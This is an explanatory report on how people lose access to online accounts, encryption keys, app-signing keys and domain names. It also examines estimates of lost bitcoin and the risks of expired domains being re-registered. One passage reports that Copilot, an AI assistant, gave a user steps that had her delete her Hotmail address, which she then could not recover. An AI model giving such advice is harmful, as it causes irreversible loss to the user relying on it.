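The few public reports of what happens in practice differ from the rules in both directions. In *Google will delete your account if you don’t use it*, alexwlchan describes a final notice saying that an unused test account "is being deleted", but that it might still be recoverable and would be permanently deleted in another six months. Google's inactivity policy doesn't mention this extra time. An Apple user in *Deleting an Apple-is account takes about 16 days* (2023) waited 16 days for confirmation of a deletion.

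Others had less time than they expected. In *Problems logging in to Microsoft non-profit*, KKMBP reported that Microsoft had disabled a non-profit account after about half a year of inactivity, without a reminder, and that the organisation couldn't use its domain with Microsoft again. A former Microsoft employee replied by citing the two-year policy. That policy is for personal accounts, so most likely a different rule applied and the customer had never seen it.

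Recovery can also require the missing account. In *Unable to regain admin access after interrupted Google Workspace signup*, a user tried to recover a deleted administrator account that Google said might be recoverable. The process ended by referring them to their domain's administrator, which was the account they were trying to recover. In Workspace, Google's service for organisations, another administrator can normally restore a deleted user for 20 days after deletion, but not if the deleted user was the only administrator.

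### Names that nobody can have

Several providers retire a deleted account's name so that a stranger can't receive the old owner's mail. Microsoft used to release inactive Outlook.com addresses to new users 360 days after deletion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft can recycle your Outlook.com email address if your account becomes inactive* (2013). A 2021 summary of changes to Microsoft's agreement stated that the company does not assign an address to another user.

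Retiring a name can also shut out its rightful owner. In *Hotmail account*, Ferreira (2025) describes trying to switch from a Hotmail address to an Outlook one by following steps from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The steps included deleting the Hotmail address and, at the end, adding it back. Microsoft's system blocked the last step because the address was on a reserved domain, and support told her she couldn't get it back. She seems to have removed the address from an account that stayed open, so the 30- or 60-day window for reopening a closed account didn't help her.

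After an owner removes a Gmail address, nobody else can ever use it. The owner can get it back by signing in to the Google account, but Gmail deletes the emails after 30 days. Apple's rule is stricter, according to the text another user quotes in a reply to Elmehdi01 (2024), *Trouble Creating New iCloud Account with Same Gmail as Deleted Account*. The owner of a deleted Apple account can't open a new one with the same address, even if the address is from another provider and still works.

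### Encryption keys in the cloud

The major cloud providers delay the deletion of encryption keys because a single key can protect an entire company's files. In AWS's key service, an administrator schedules the deletion and sets a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Nobody can encrypt or decrypt with the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. Google Cloud's key service also waits 30 days by default. Whoever creates the key can choose a different period, from 24 hours to 120 days, but can't change it afterwards.

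Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Key Vault, uses soft delete, which hides a deleted key but keeps it restorable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default). Someone with the right permission can end this period early by purging the key. An optional setting called purge protection prevents everyone, including Microsoft, from doing so, and the customer can't switch it off once it is on. It is mainly useful against an intruder or an angry administrator, who may well purge a key after deliberately deleting it.

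A waiting period only helps if somebody notices in time. Suppose a company reads its encrypted backups once every $T$ days, as a test, and someone schedules the key for deletion at a random point between tests. If the waiting period is $w$ days, the chance that a test fails while the company can still cancel is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{T}\right)$$

If a company runs a test every 90 days, a 30-day waiting period gives it a one-in-three chance of finding out before the key is deleted. A 7-day period gives it a chance of about 8%, and with Azure's default of 90 days it always finds out in time. An alert helps much more than a longer wait, since it can warn the administrator on the first day. AWS customers can also set up an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion.

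Daily use of the data may not reveal the problem. When an AWS server attaches an encrypted disk, the key service decrypts a smaller key for that disk, and the server's host keeps it in memory. The server can therefore keep reading the disk during the waiting period and after the main key is deleted. Access fails only when someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it, which may be months later. An administrator who is unsure about a key can disable it instead, which can be reversed at any time. But a running server can also keep reading the disk after the key is disabled, so the administrator should test whether the disk needs the key by detaching and reattaching it before deleting the key.

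### Recovery keys for disks and devices

A BitLocker recovery key doesn't expire, but it can be lost when the account that stores it does. Many Windows PCs encrypt their disks during setup and save the recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account, so the owner may never have seen it. Suppose someone stores a laptop for three years and stops using the account. If a hardware or firmware change then makes Windows require the recovery key, an owner who didn't print a copy may find that the key was deleted with the account a year earlier.

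Apple's Advanced Data Protection gives owners more control over their iCloud data but also more ways to lose access to it. By default, Apple has keys to most iCloud backups, photos and files, so it can help an owner who has forgotten their password. Advanced Data Protection moves those keys to the owner's devices. According to Apple, the owner must first create a recovery key or name a recovery contact, a person whose device can generate a code to help the owner regain access. Apple can't recover the protected data, and takes no responsibility if the contact can't or won't help. The feature doesn't cover email, contacts or calendars.

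Requiring owners to set up a recovery method has an advantage over BitLocker's automatic setup, because they at least learn that the method exists. But the method may no longer work in five years. For example, an owner who names a spouse as the recovery contact and later divorces has to remember to change it.

Apple also lets people protect an account with physical security keys, small devices that they plug in or tap when signing in. Someone who loses all their security keys and trusted devices loses the account permanently. An account with two security keys and one trusted phone scores 3 in Büttner and Gruschka's count (leaving the password aside), but an owner who carries all three in the same bag can lose them in one theft.

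### Two keys for one Android app

Android developers can lose a signing key or an upload key, but only the loss of the signing key is final. Phones normally install an update only if its signature, made with the signing key, matches that of the installed app. This stops a stranger from replacing a banking app with a fake. The upload key proves to Google Play, Google's app store, that a new version comes from the developer. Google's *Use Play App Signing* describes an arrangement in which the developer signs the app with the upload key, then Google checks it and signs it again with the signing key.

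If a developer loses the upload key, Google can replace it. The developer creates a new key, exports its public certificate and submits a reset request in their Play account. The signing key stays the same, so phones accept the next update. ahmedfgad's *Android signing notes* estimates that the reset takes a day or two.

If the developer managed the signing key alone and lost it, Google can't reset it. Google could correct its own records, but every phone with the app would still reject an update with the wrong signature. Joining Google's scheme at this point doesn't help, because the developer would have to hand over a copy of the lost key. Android lets a developer change signing keys, but the developer needs the old key to authorize the new one.

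The developer ahmedfgad faced this choice with CoinTex, an old game whose key was lost. If Google had the signing key, he could reset the upload key and keep his users. If not, he would have to publish a new app under a new identifier. The old listing would stay up, but he couldn't update it, and existing users would keep the old version until they installed the new app themselves.

New apps rarely have this problem because Google Play now enrols them automatically. A developer with special security requirements can still keep the signing key in their own Google Cloud project. Google discourages this because it prevents disaster recovery by Google Play. The developer would depend on the key service's waiting period, which could be as short as 24 hours.

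### A .com name from expiry to release

Suppose a company's .com name expires on 1 March 2027. ICANN requires the registrar to send reminders about a month and about a week before that date. On 1 March, Verisign, the registry for .com, automatically extends the registration by a year and charges the registrar. The registrar gets its money back if it deletes the name within 45 days. The public record may therefore show an expiry date in 2028 even though the company has paid nothing, and an administrator who checks only that date could conclude that the renewal worked.

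The registrar must send another notice within five days of expiry, unless it has already deleted the name. It can let the company renew for the full 45 days, usually until 15 April, but it doesn't have to. If it allows the full 45 days, it must interrupt DNS for at least the last eight days before deletion, so the website and email will fail by 7 April at the latest. Many registrars interrupt DNS much sooner.

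Deletion starts a 30-day redemption period. The registry keeps the name out of DNS and blocks transfers, so the company can restore it only through the registrar that deleted it. ICANN requires registrars to publish their restoration fees but doesn't cap them. If the name isn't restored, it enters pending deletion for five days, during which nobody can restore or register it. The registry then releases the name, and drop-catching services compete to register it as soon as it becomes available.

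| Stage | Registrar waits 45 days | Registrar deletes on the day of expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 1 March to 15 April | None |
| Redemption period | 15 April to 15 May | 1 to 31 March |
| Pending deletion | 15 to 20 May | 31 March to 5 April |
| Release | 20 May | 5 April |

If the registrar waits $g$ days before deleting, the name is free again after

$$g + 30 + 5 \text{ days}, \qquad 0 \le g \le 45$$

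which is between 35 and 80 days. The registrar may keep the name longer in special circumstances, such as a court order, the owner's bankruptcy or a billing dispute.

A company that ignores the emails and reacts only when its website fails has fewer than 80 days to recover the domain name. On the longest path, the site could stay up until 7 April, which would leave 38 days. On the shortest path, the site fails on 1 March, which leaves 30 days. The longest path adds 45 days, but it may give this company only eight more days to act.

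An owner can also lose the name sooner, because many registrars' contracts allow them to sell an expired name instead of deleting it, and the redemption period begins only with deletion. ICANN's policy lets the former holder renew until DNS has been interrupted for at least eight days. Under these rules, a buyer could have the name little more than a week after expiry. Registrars commonly wait longer, but an owner who plans to use the redemption period should check the contract first.

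ICANN's recovery policy doesn't cover country endings such as .uk or .de, so a company with the same name under .com, .uk and .de has three different deadlines. The .uk registry suspends a name 30 days after expiry and cancels it after 90 days. The holder can renew it until it is cancelled. The Dutch registry, for .nl, puts a cancelled name in quarantine for 40 days, during which only the former holder can get it back. At the German registry, .de names have no fixed expiry date and continue until someone ends the contract. A deleted .de name then has a 30-day redemption period. If a registrar stops managing a name without deleting it, the registry contacts the holder directly.

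### Should the provider keep a recovery key?

A provider can restore a lost key only if it keeps a copy, which others can then try to get. If a laptop's recovery key is stored in its owner's Microsoft account, a thief who steals the laptop and breaks into the account can unlock the disk. Police can request the key from the provider instead of the owner. Microsoft confirmed to Forbes in January 2026 that it gives BitLocker recovery keys to authorities that present a valid legal order. It receives about 20 such requests a year, and in many cases can't comply because the owner never stored the key with it.

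Supporters of letting providers hold keys think ordinary owners are more likely to lose a key written on paper than to be investigated. Critics answer that storing keys centrally exposes every owner to the same breach or change in the law, including journalists and others who are in more danger from a government than from losing their own keys. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

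Android app signing raises the same dispute, with the added risk that anyone who has the signing key could sign an altered app. Some developers object to giving Google that power, although most seem more likely to lose their key than to have Google misuse it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different owners in mind. A provider-held key is probably the safer default for a family's photo collection, while a lawyer with confidential files has good reason to refuse one. Some designs avoid the choice. Apple can store a backup of a user's saved passwords in hardware that opens only with the user's device passcode and destroys the record after ten wrong attempts. A user who has lost every device can still recover the passwords this way, but only if they remember a passcode.

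### How long should a deletion stay reversible?

A longer delay before deletion becomes permanent protects people who delete something by accident or whose account is deleted by an intruder. But it also keeps data that people wanted erased. Someone who deletes messages before a violent partner can find them may want them gone immediately.

EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and companies normally have a month to report what they have done about a request. But the same law requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss. Google's retention policy describes safe deletion as protection against accidental loss and complete deletion as important for users' peace of mind. Google's *Updating our inactive account policies* gives shorter retention of personal data as a reason for the two-year limit on dormant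 accounts.

Providers can reduce the conflict by hiding deleted data at once and keeping it only for recovery. They can also let the owner choose the recovery period, as Microsoft does with 30 or 60 days, but an intruder who closes the account can make that choice too. A fixed minimum period, with notices sent to several addresses, would protect better against intruders, and owners who prove their identity again could have their data erased immediately. However, someone fleeing an abuser may be unable to pass that extra check quickly.

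Backups make it hard for outsiders to tell when deleted data can no longer be recovered. Google Cloud commits to removing deleted customer data from all its systems within about 180 days, but a customer's chance of recovering it can end much sooner. The internal recovery period is at most 30 days, and Google may use cryptographic erasure before the backups expire.

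## How often keys and accounts are lost

Nobody keeps a register of lost keys, so researchers can only estimate how many there are. Most of the estimates concern Bitcoin, because its public ledger shows when each coin last moved. In 2017 Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency ledgers, estimated that nearly 4 million bitcoins, about a fifth of the supply, were lost forever. This figure is widely repeated, but it depends heavily on what the company assumed about coins that had not moved for years.

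### How Chainalysis reached its estimate

Roberts and Rapp (2017), in *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says*, reported that Chainalysis put the number of lost bitcoins between 2.78 and 3.79 million, which was 17% to 23% of the coins that existed at the time. The company divided the supply into groups by age and recent activity, then estimated how much of each group was lost:

| Group of coins | What Chainalysis assumed or found |
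|---|---|
| Mined in 2017 | None lost |
| Moved within the past year | About 2% lost, based on reports of losses it collected online |
| Held for one to two years | Very few lost |
| Held by long-term investors for two to seven years | 30% lost in the low estimate, more in the high one |
| Mined in 2009 and 2010 | A large share of all losses |
| Linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor | All lost, about 1 million |

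The gap of about a million coins between the low and high estimates comes from the long-term investors. Chainalysis had some evidence about them because developers had copied Bitcoin's ledger that summer to start a rival currency, Bitcoin Cash. Anyone with the key to an old bitcoin could now also spend a unit of Bitcoin Cash, so some long-inactive owners made a transaction, which showed that they still had their keys. Owners who stayed inactive may have lost their keys, missed the news or preferred not to touch their savings. Chainalysis kept most of its method confidential, so outsiders can't check how it turned this evidence into a percentage.

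Both ends of the range count Satoshi's coins as lost. Nobody had heard from Satoshi since 2011, but that doesn't prove the keys are lost. Without those coins, the estimate would be about 1.8 to 2.8 million.

### What other estimates assume

Unchained (2018), a company that lends money against bitcoin, estimated that 3 to 3.8 million bitcoin were lost, based only on how long coins had been idle. When the price rose steeply in 2017, many coins that had been idle for three to five years moved, but the number idle for more than five years barely changed. Unchained concluded that most of these older coins were lost, which gave the estimate of 3 million. It then found that coins stopped moving in response to the price after roughly four years idle, and counted all coins older than that to get 3.8 million.

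Unchained found it encouraging that its result was so close to Chainalysis's, but neither estimate is an independent check on the other because both companies treated a coin's failure to move as evidence of loss. Later data also weaken Unchained's argument about the price. *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up* (Roberts, 2024) reports that Chainalysis found only seven occasions when activity in long-dormant wallets was clearly correlated with price changes that week. If owners who still have their keys often ignore the price, coins that did not move in 2017 were not necessarily lost.

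By 2020, Chainalysis was using a simpler rule, counting every coin that had not moved for five years as lost. This came to 3.72 million coins, or 20% of the supply (The Daily Hodl, 2020). The total is close to the 2017 figure, but the rule's results change greatly as the ledger gets older. *Navigating Bitcoin Storage*, a 2025 report by the US bitcoin company River, counts over 6 million coins that have been idle for at least five years. The number of lost coins is unlikely to have risen by more than 60% in five years. More likely, many people who bought bitcoin before 2020 have kept it.

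Other estimates are much lower because they count fewer dormant coins. In 2019, Coin Metrics, another data company, counted about 1.5 million coins that had last moved before July 2010, when the first exchanges opened. According to The Daily Hodl, Coin Metrics reasoned that people had little incentive to back up coins they could not yet sell. CryptoSlate put Coin Metrics' total, including some smaller categories, at just over 1.6 million.

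River estimates that 1.57 million bitcoin are permanently lost. According to CryptoSlate, River leaves out Satoshi's coins and assigns each remaining dormant coin a probability of loss that increases with the time since it last moved. This makes more sense than counting every coin as lost after five years without moving, although River still has to choose the probabilities.

*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) cites an actuarial estimate by Au and colleagues that $7.3 billion of bitcoin had been lost up to June 2020. If they valued the coins at about $9,400 each, the price implied by The Daily Hodl's figures for that month, they counted roughly 780,000 lost coins, about a fifth of Chainalysis's number.

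| Estimate | Coins counted as lost | Satoshi's coins | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2017 | A share of each age group | Included | 2.78–3.79 |
| Unchained, 2018 | All those idle for more than about four or five years | Included | 3–3.8 |
| Coin Metrics, 2019 | Mainly those idle since before July 2010 | Included | 1.6 |
| Chainalysis, 2020 | All those idle for five years | Included | 3.72 |
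| River, 2025 | A share that increases with time idle | Left out | 1.57 |

The data company Glassnode publishes several estimates of lost coins on one chart. Its lower bounds count only coins with strong evidence of loss, such as mining rewards that nobody has ever spent, while its upper bounds also count coins that probably belong to committed investors. Glassnode states that no single method of this kind can prove a coin is lost. Glassnode calls the five-year rule one of its best estimates, and that rule would now give about four times River's total.

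### How "nearly 4 million" spread

The headline on Roberts and Rapp's article gave only the high estimate, rounded up. The article explained the range and the assumption about Satoshi, but many later writers repeated the headline figure without either. Unchained gave the full range but credited the article to *Forbes* instead of *Fortune*.

*Bits Under the Mattress* (2021), a research paper on how people manage cryptocurrency, says nearly 4 million bitcoins are believed to be gone because of lost or forgotten keys. Nairametrics (2020), a Nigerian business news site, attributed about 4 million lost coins to owners who died without giving their relatives access, citing the company Coincover. Chainalysis's 2017 method could not have separated deaths from other causes, because most of its estimate was based on how long coins had been idle. Nairametrics may have had another source, but its figure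 is more likely Chainalysis's total with a new explanation.

Percentages have spread in the same way. *Phoenix* (2021), a paper on a design for safer wallets, cites a 2019 study for the claim that 20% of all mined bitcoin is lost. Twenty percent is the middle of Chainalysis's 2017 range and the share it published in 2020. According to FXStreet (2022), when Cointelegraph asked about the 3.7 million figure, Chainalysis's research director, Kim Grauer, called it a "bit old".

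River still publishes two estimates of lost bitcoin. Its report gives 1.57 million, while its help page, *What happens to lost bitcoin?*, gives nearly 4 million. The report's opening figure of more than 3 million doesn't confirm the older estimates, because it includes coins that exchanges lost through theft and bankruptcy. Thieves usually have working keys to the coins they steal, so those coins can still circulate. CryptoSlate's article on River's estimate values 1.6 million lost coins at "over $1.5 billion", or less than $1,000 each, although a bitcoin cost about $92,000 in November 2024.

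### Old wallets that become active again

The ledger records transactions but not the loss of keys, so a coin whose owner threw away the key in 2012 looks the same as one whose owner has kept the key in a safe since then. An owner can show that a coin isn't lost by moving it or signing a message with the key, but nobody can show that a coin is lost. Even an owner who swears that the key is gone might find a copy or be lying, perhaps to avoid tax or a divorce settlement.

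The only direct way to check a dormancy rule is to count how many supposedly lost coins move later. Chainalysis did this for wallets inactive since 2014. According to Roberts, in March 2024 about 1.75 million wallets had been idle for at least ten years and held 1.8 million bitcoins, not counting Satoshi's. In the last week of that month, 172 old wallets became active, and all but three of them had fewer than 50 bitcoins.

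Roberts describes that week as typical. At the same pace, the number becoming active in a year would be

$$\frac{172 \times 52}{1{,}750{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

of the total, or one wallet in 200. Since one person may own many wallets, the share of owners could be smaller. But over several years the coins add up. Hundreds of thousands of bitcoins that Chainalysis's rule would have classified as lost have moved since 2018. Roberts expects the remaining 1.8 million to level off at around 1.5 million, in which case even a ten-year rule counts a fifth too many.

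Some of the coins that moved came from the group that seemed most certain to be lost. In April 2024, the owner of a wallet that had been idle for nearly 14 years sent $50 million in bitcoin to an exchange. According to FXStreet, 50 bitcoins mined in February 2009, a month after Bitcoin started, moved in 2020. Those 50 bitcoins would have counted as lost under Coin Metrics' cut-off of July 2010.

These cases show that a dormancy rule can wrongly count a wallet as lost, and a low reactivation rate doesn't confirm that the rest are lost. Most of the other 199 wallets in every 200 could belong to people who have their keys and don't want to sell, or to nobody. When an old coin does move, the ledger shows only that somebody has the key. That person could be an heir, a thief or, in future, someone who has computed the key with a quantum computer.

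### Coins that nobody can ever spend

For a small number of coins, the ledger contains evidence that no usable key exists. Glassnode counts three kinds of such coins. Miners have sometimes claimed less than their full reward, so the remainder was never created. Some people have attached coins to OP_RETURN, an instruction for storing data in the ledger, and Bitcoin's software leaves those coins off its list of spendable ones. Others have sent coins to burn addresses, which someone made up as text instead of generating from a private key.

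Software errors have destroyed coins too. The Daily Hodl reports that Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, sent about 2,609 bitcoins to what was in effect an empty public key.

Burn addresses are harder to count because they have no standard format. In *Bitcoin Burn Addresses*, El Khatib and Legout (2025) searched all 1.28 billion addresses that had appeared in the ledger by April 2024. Only about 43 million had never sent any coins, and any burn address must be among them.

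They began by looking for addresses that did not seem random, using Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the characters in a text are distributed:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the address's characters that are $c$. An address of 34 different characters would score about 5.1, and one with 20 Xs and 14 other characters that each appear once would score about 2.5. Most real addresses score between 4 and 5, so El Khatib and Legout manually classified the 208,656 addresses that scored below 4. They identified an address as a burn address if it had never sent coins and contained words, a repeating pattern or an unusually small set of characters, and found 2,082 of them.

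An address that contains a word may still have a working key. Some people create "vanity addresses" by generating huge numbers of keys until one produces an address containing, for example, their name. Each additional chosen character makes the search 58 times longer in Bitcoin's older address format. El Khatib and Legout calculate that 11 chosen characters would take about 792,000 years at one attempt per microsecond, so they accepted only addresses with at least that many. They required 13 in the newer format, which uses 32 characters.

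The threshold of 11 chosen characters isn't completely safe, because a search can run on many machines at once. A million machines, each making a million attempts a second, would need under ten months to match 11 characters. The same machines would need about six quadrillion years to match 20, and many burn addresses consist almost entirely of chosen text.

El Khatib and Legout then trained a small neural network on their hand-sorted examples, using the characters in each address and their positions. They ran it on the 43 million addresses that had never sent coins, checked by hand every one that it classified as a burn address, added the confirmed ones to the training data, and repeated the process. By the third round, the model had classified 9,672 addresses as burn addresses, of which 7,905 passed the manual check. Many of the rejected addresses were vanity addresses.

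The 7,905 addresses contain 3,197.61 bitcoins, or 0.016% of the supply. They were worth $295 million in November 2024 but amount to less than a thousandth of Chainalysis's high estimate from 2017. More than 99% of the coins are in three addresses, and 95% of the addresses each received no more than 0.0001 bitcoin, about $9.

The method misses burn addresses that have no visible pattern. For example, someone stored an animated image across 100 addresses, and the model found only 16 of them. Since people who store images this way usually send tiny amounts, the missed addresses probably add little to the total.

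El Khatib and Legout say it is an overstatement to call coins sent to invented addresses "provably unspendable", as is usual. An address in the older format is a 160-bit hash, and there are about $2^{256}$ private keys, so on average around $2^{96}$ keys should match each possible address, including invented ones. The coins can't be spent in practice because nobody can find any of those keys.

Most of these coins were also destroyed on purpose, not lost by accident. The addresses that received the most belonged to schemes in which people destroyed bitcoin, for example to receive tokens of a new currency called Counterparty. Other people used burn addresses to store birthday greetings, jokes and song lyrics. So even the best-proven count of destroyed coins can't serve as a minimum for the number of lost keys.

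### What cryptocurrency users report

Surveys can record what happened to users, which the ledger can't show. In an early example, *The Other Side of the Coin* (2016), Krombholz and colleagues surveyed 990 Bitcoin users and found that 22% had lost money through a security breach or their own mistakes.

That percentage covers much more than lost keys. Keuper, who writes a German blog on banking, quotes further results from the study by Krombholz and colleagues. About half of those who had lost money blamed their own error. Of those with losses, 77.6% preferred not to say whether they had been able to recover their keys, and 65% of those who did answer had not recovered them.

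These percentages correspond to about 218 people with losses, 49 who answered the question about recovery, and 32 who could not recover their keys. The share of the sample that had permanently lost a key was between about 3%, if everyone who declined to answer got their keys back, and about 20%, if none of them did. The participants reported losing about 661 bitcoins in total, roughly three for each person with a loss, but Krombholz and colleagues didn't ask when, so a loss from 2010, when a bitcoin cost less than a dollar, counts the same as one from the month before the survey.

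*Bits Under the Mattress* (Abramova, 2022) reports a later, more carefully sampled survey of 395 cryptocurrency users from Europe and North America, conducted in early 2020. The researchers recruited 195 through cryptocurrency communities and 200 through a commercial panel, because enthusiasts alone would not represent ordinary users. But the survey was mainly about how people perceive risks and store their keys, so it does not give a more recent rate of loss.

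Even a mixed sample of current users leaves out people who gave up cryptocurrency after losing everything. In both of Abramova's groups, the median participant had three to four years of experience. Suppose 1,000 people buy bitcoin, 100 permanently lose their keys, and half of those 100 then stop using it. A survey of the remaining 950 would find 50 losses, or 5.3%, when the true share is 10%. People who have lost money might also be more willing to answer questions about security, which would bias the estimate upward.

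Mai, Pfeffer and colleagues interviewed 29 people about how they thought cryptocurrency worked and what could threaten it. They found misconceptions that put users' security and privacy at risk, and concluded that current wallets and exchanges don't protect people from the consequences. Such misconceptions can make a key easier to lose, for example if someone believes that the company behind a wallet app could restore it. The interviews can help explain how people lose keys, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often misconceptions lead to a lost key.

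### Testing account recovery from outside

Email and cloud accounts have no public ledger, so researchers outside the provider can't count dormant ones. But they can open their own accounts and test what happens when a credential is missing.

Researchers who checked websites by hand have found that 80% to 89% let users reset a password by email, so forgetting a password is usually a minor problem for someone who can still read their email. Losing a second factor, such as a phone that generates login codes, is more serious. Only about 42% of the sites in earlier studies supported a second factor, but those sites hold some of the accounts that people most want to protect.

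Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to log in with a password and at least one other proof of identity. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2023) evaluated how websites deal with users who have lost a second factor. It found that most sites with MFA gave poor guidance on recovery in their help pages, or none. Users may therefore not learn about backup codes until it is too late to create them.

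The study covers both security and usability because a recovery procedure can fail by letting a thief in or by locking the owner out. If support staff switch off the second factor for anyone who asks by email, owners are rarely locked out, but a thief who has broken into the mailbox gets in just as easily. If staff never switch it off, they keep out the thief but also any owner who has lost their phone. A site with few lockouts might therefore have good recovery or weak security.

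The outcome of a recovery request can also differ between two users of the same site. *Is it Really You Who Forgot the Password?* examined risk-based account recovery, in which a service asks for more proof when a request looks suspicious. The study tested five services from different virtual locations and with different second-factor settings, and confirmed the practice at three. An owner who loses a phone on holiday and tries to recover an account from a borrowed laptop may face a harder check than one who tries from home.

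It is difficult to convert an audit of account recovery into a success rate for real users. A researcher's test account usually has little history, so a service might treat it with more suspicion than an account someone has used for ten years. The researcher also knows the password and isn't in a hurry. If an audit weights every website equally, a small forum counts as much as an email provider that a person's other accounts depend on.

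### Is there an annual rate of loss?

No reliable annual rate of loss exists for keys or accounts. To calculate one, a researcher would have to follow a group of people who all start with working access for a year, then count those who cannot regain access at the end, including any who stop responding. None of the ledger estimates, surveys or audits above does this.

Several published numbers can be mistaken for annual rates of loss. One of them measures how fast the bitcoin supply is ageing. Fidelity Digital Assets, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Fidelity, reported in June 2025 that an average of 566 bitcoins a day were reaching ten years without moving. That is about 207,000 a year, more than miners were creating. These coins had last moved in 2015, and Fidelity attributes much of the growth in unmoved coins to the conviction of long-term holders.

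River's report dates 98% of its estimated losses to before 2020. The other 2% is about 31,000 coins, or around 6,000 a year, which would be 0.03% of the supply. This estimate of recent losses is bound to be small, because River's method gives a low probability of loss to any coin that has moved recently. A coin whose key was lost in 2024 looks the same as the more than 12 million others that had not moved for a year.

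The 22% from Krombholz and colleagues can't be converted to an annual rate either, because the result depends on how long the participants had owned bitcoin. If the risk was constant, 22% would mean losses of about 12% a year if all of them had owned it for two years, or about 5% a year if they had owned it for five. Both figures would include thefts and keys that people later recovered.

Early Bitcoin owners had less reason to be careful, so averaging total losses over all the years since Bitcoin began would exaggerate today's risk. Unchained dates the change to mid-2011, when the price rose from under $1 to $33 within a few months and hobby miners realised that their keys were worth protecting. Most wallets now also have recovery phrases, so the annual rate of loss has probably fallen, although an owner who loses one phrase can now lose every coin in the wallet.

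The annual rate of permanent lockout from accounts is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{lockout rate} = \text{rate of losing all usual credentials} \times \text{share who fail to recover}$$

Audits provide some evidence about the second, but there is hardly any about the first. Providers can best measure both, because they know how many accounts are in use, how many people ask for help and how many they turn away. They could also contact a sample of people who started a recovery and never finished it, but they would still miss owners who assumed recovery was hopeless and didn't ask for help.

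## What happens when others register expired domains

Researchers can count expired domains that someone registers again, because the registry gives the name a new creation date, whereas nobody can count lost keys directly. Several researchers have also bought expired names to see what still arrives there.

Someone who registers an expired domain gets only the name. The previous holder's old emails stay with its mail provider, and its files stay on its servers. But the people and computers that relied on the name keep using it, and the new holder decides where their messages and visits go. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) called this inheritance "residual trust".

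### What the new holder inherits

The new holder can accept mail for every address at the domain, including those of staff who left years ago. Customers keep writing to these addresses, and online services keep sending invoices and notices, which reveal where the previous holder has accounts. The new holder can then request password resets from those services. *Used domain names are valuable*, by the Dutch registry SIDN, gives this as one reason people want used names.

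Registering expired domains doesn't take much money. Belgian ethical hacker Inti De Ceukelaire bought 107 domains that had belonged to police zones, hospitals, and social and legal services for €8 each, or €856 in total. They gave him access to 848 professional email addresses, according to Outpost24's *How to track down your expired domain names before hackers do*.

People also keep visiting the expired domain through bookmarks, search results and links on other sites. The risk is greater when another website automatically loads files from the domain, because visitors' browsers may run whatever code the new holder supplies. *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024) describes a 2021 attack of this kind, in which criminals registered the expired domain of a defunct WordPress plugin and used it to inject malicious code.

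In 2026, Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, described a similar attack that took years to develop. Major media websites had embedded links to a domain that delivered files for a marketing service. The domain expired after a larger company bought the startup behind the service, and apparently nobody noticed that the links had stopped working. In February 2026, a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

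Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) don't prevent any of this. They protect data on its way to whoever controls the domain, and a new holder can get a valid certificate for that domain. The browser cannot warn visitors that the domain has changed hands.

An organisation can lose mail because somebody else's domain expired. The DNS record for incoming mail lists servers in order of preference. watchTowr's *The Perils of Expired Domains* describes organisations that had moved to a large cloud provider but left a former supplier's server at the top of the list. When the supplier's domain expired, senders couldn't reach the first server and used the second, so mail still arrived and nobody had a reason to check the record. Anyone could then have registered the supplier's domain for about $8 and received the organisations' mail. watchTowr found the problem across its client base, especially on subdomains,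 but it sells a service that looks for such weaknesses and didn't publish a count.

Criminals also let domains expire, and some hacked computers contain a backdoor, a hidden way in, that keeps contacting a domain the attacker once used. According to Strategic Revenue, watchTowr worked with the Shadowserver Foundation to register many such domains before other attackers could, and some of the backdoors were on government and university servers. Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes groups that buy expired malicious domains and redirect visitors from websites that earlier attackers had compromised.

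### Buying the name back

Infoblox lost one of its domains after missing a few emails. It had used the domain only internally, so nobody noticed the loss immediately. The new owner wanted $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined to pay, and the asking price has since risen to over $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox they had faced demands of more than $100,000.

A former holder who pays to get a domain back controls it only from that day on. The interim holder still has every message that arrived in the meantime, and the former holder can't find out what those messages were because they went to someone else's server. If one contained a password reset link, the interim holder may have entered an account, downloaded its contents, and replaced the recovery address. Control of the domain then no longer gives access to that account, and the former holder must convince the provider that the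 reset was fraudulent even though the link went to the registered address.

The interim holder may also keep a working certificate for the domain after their registration ends. A certificate authority checks who controls a domain when it issues the certificate, and browsers accept the certificate until it expires or the authority revokes it. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) examined certificates for newly registered domains whose registration had since ended, and found that the median certificate remained valid for another 75 days. To misuse one, the interim holder would still have to divert visitors to another server, which is much harder without the domain.

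After buying back an expired domain, it is safest to assume that someone has entered every account registered to an email address there. The owner should change the passwords, end all open sessions, check the recovery addresses and replace any access keys. These steps prevent further access, but they can't undo the exposure of any personnel files a stranger has already read.

### How many expired names find a new holder

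Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registered domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to 20% of all new registrations. About 50,400 of these had generic endings such as .com, and the rest had country endings. The share was 24.5% for .com and nearly 30% for .net and .xyz.

Drop-catching services register some expired domains, sometimes within a second of their release. A customer can place a backorder for a name, and if several customers want the same one, the service may auction it. DropCatch.com, one of these services, registered a median of 3,568 previously registered names a day in 2026, behind only the large registrars GoDaddy and Namecheap.

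Infoblox counted a domain as re-registered when a name in its historical records reappeared with a new creation date. This method misses expired names that a registrar sells before deletion, since they keep their original date. It also misses many country domains, because their registries don't publish creation dates. The true number of expired names that change hands is probably higher than Infoblox's count.

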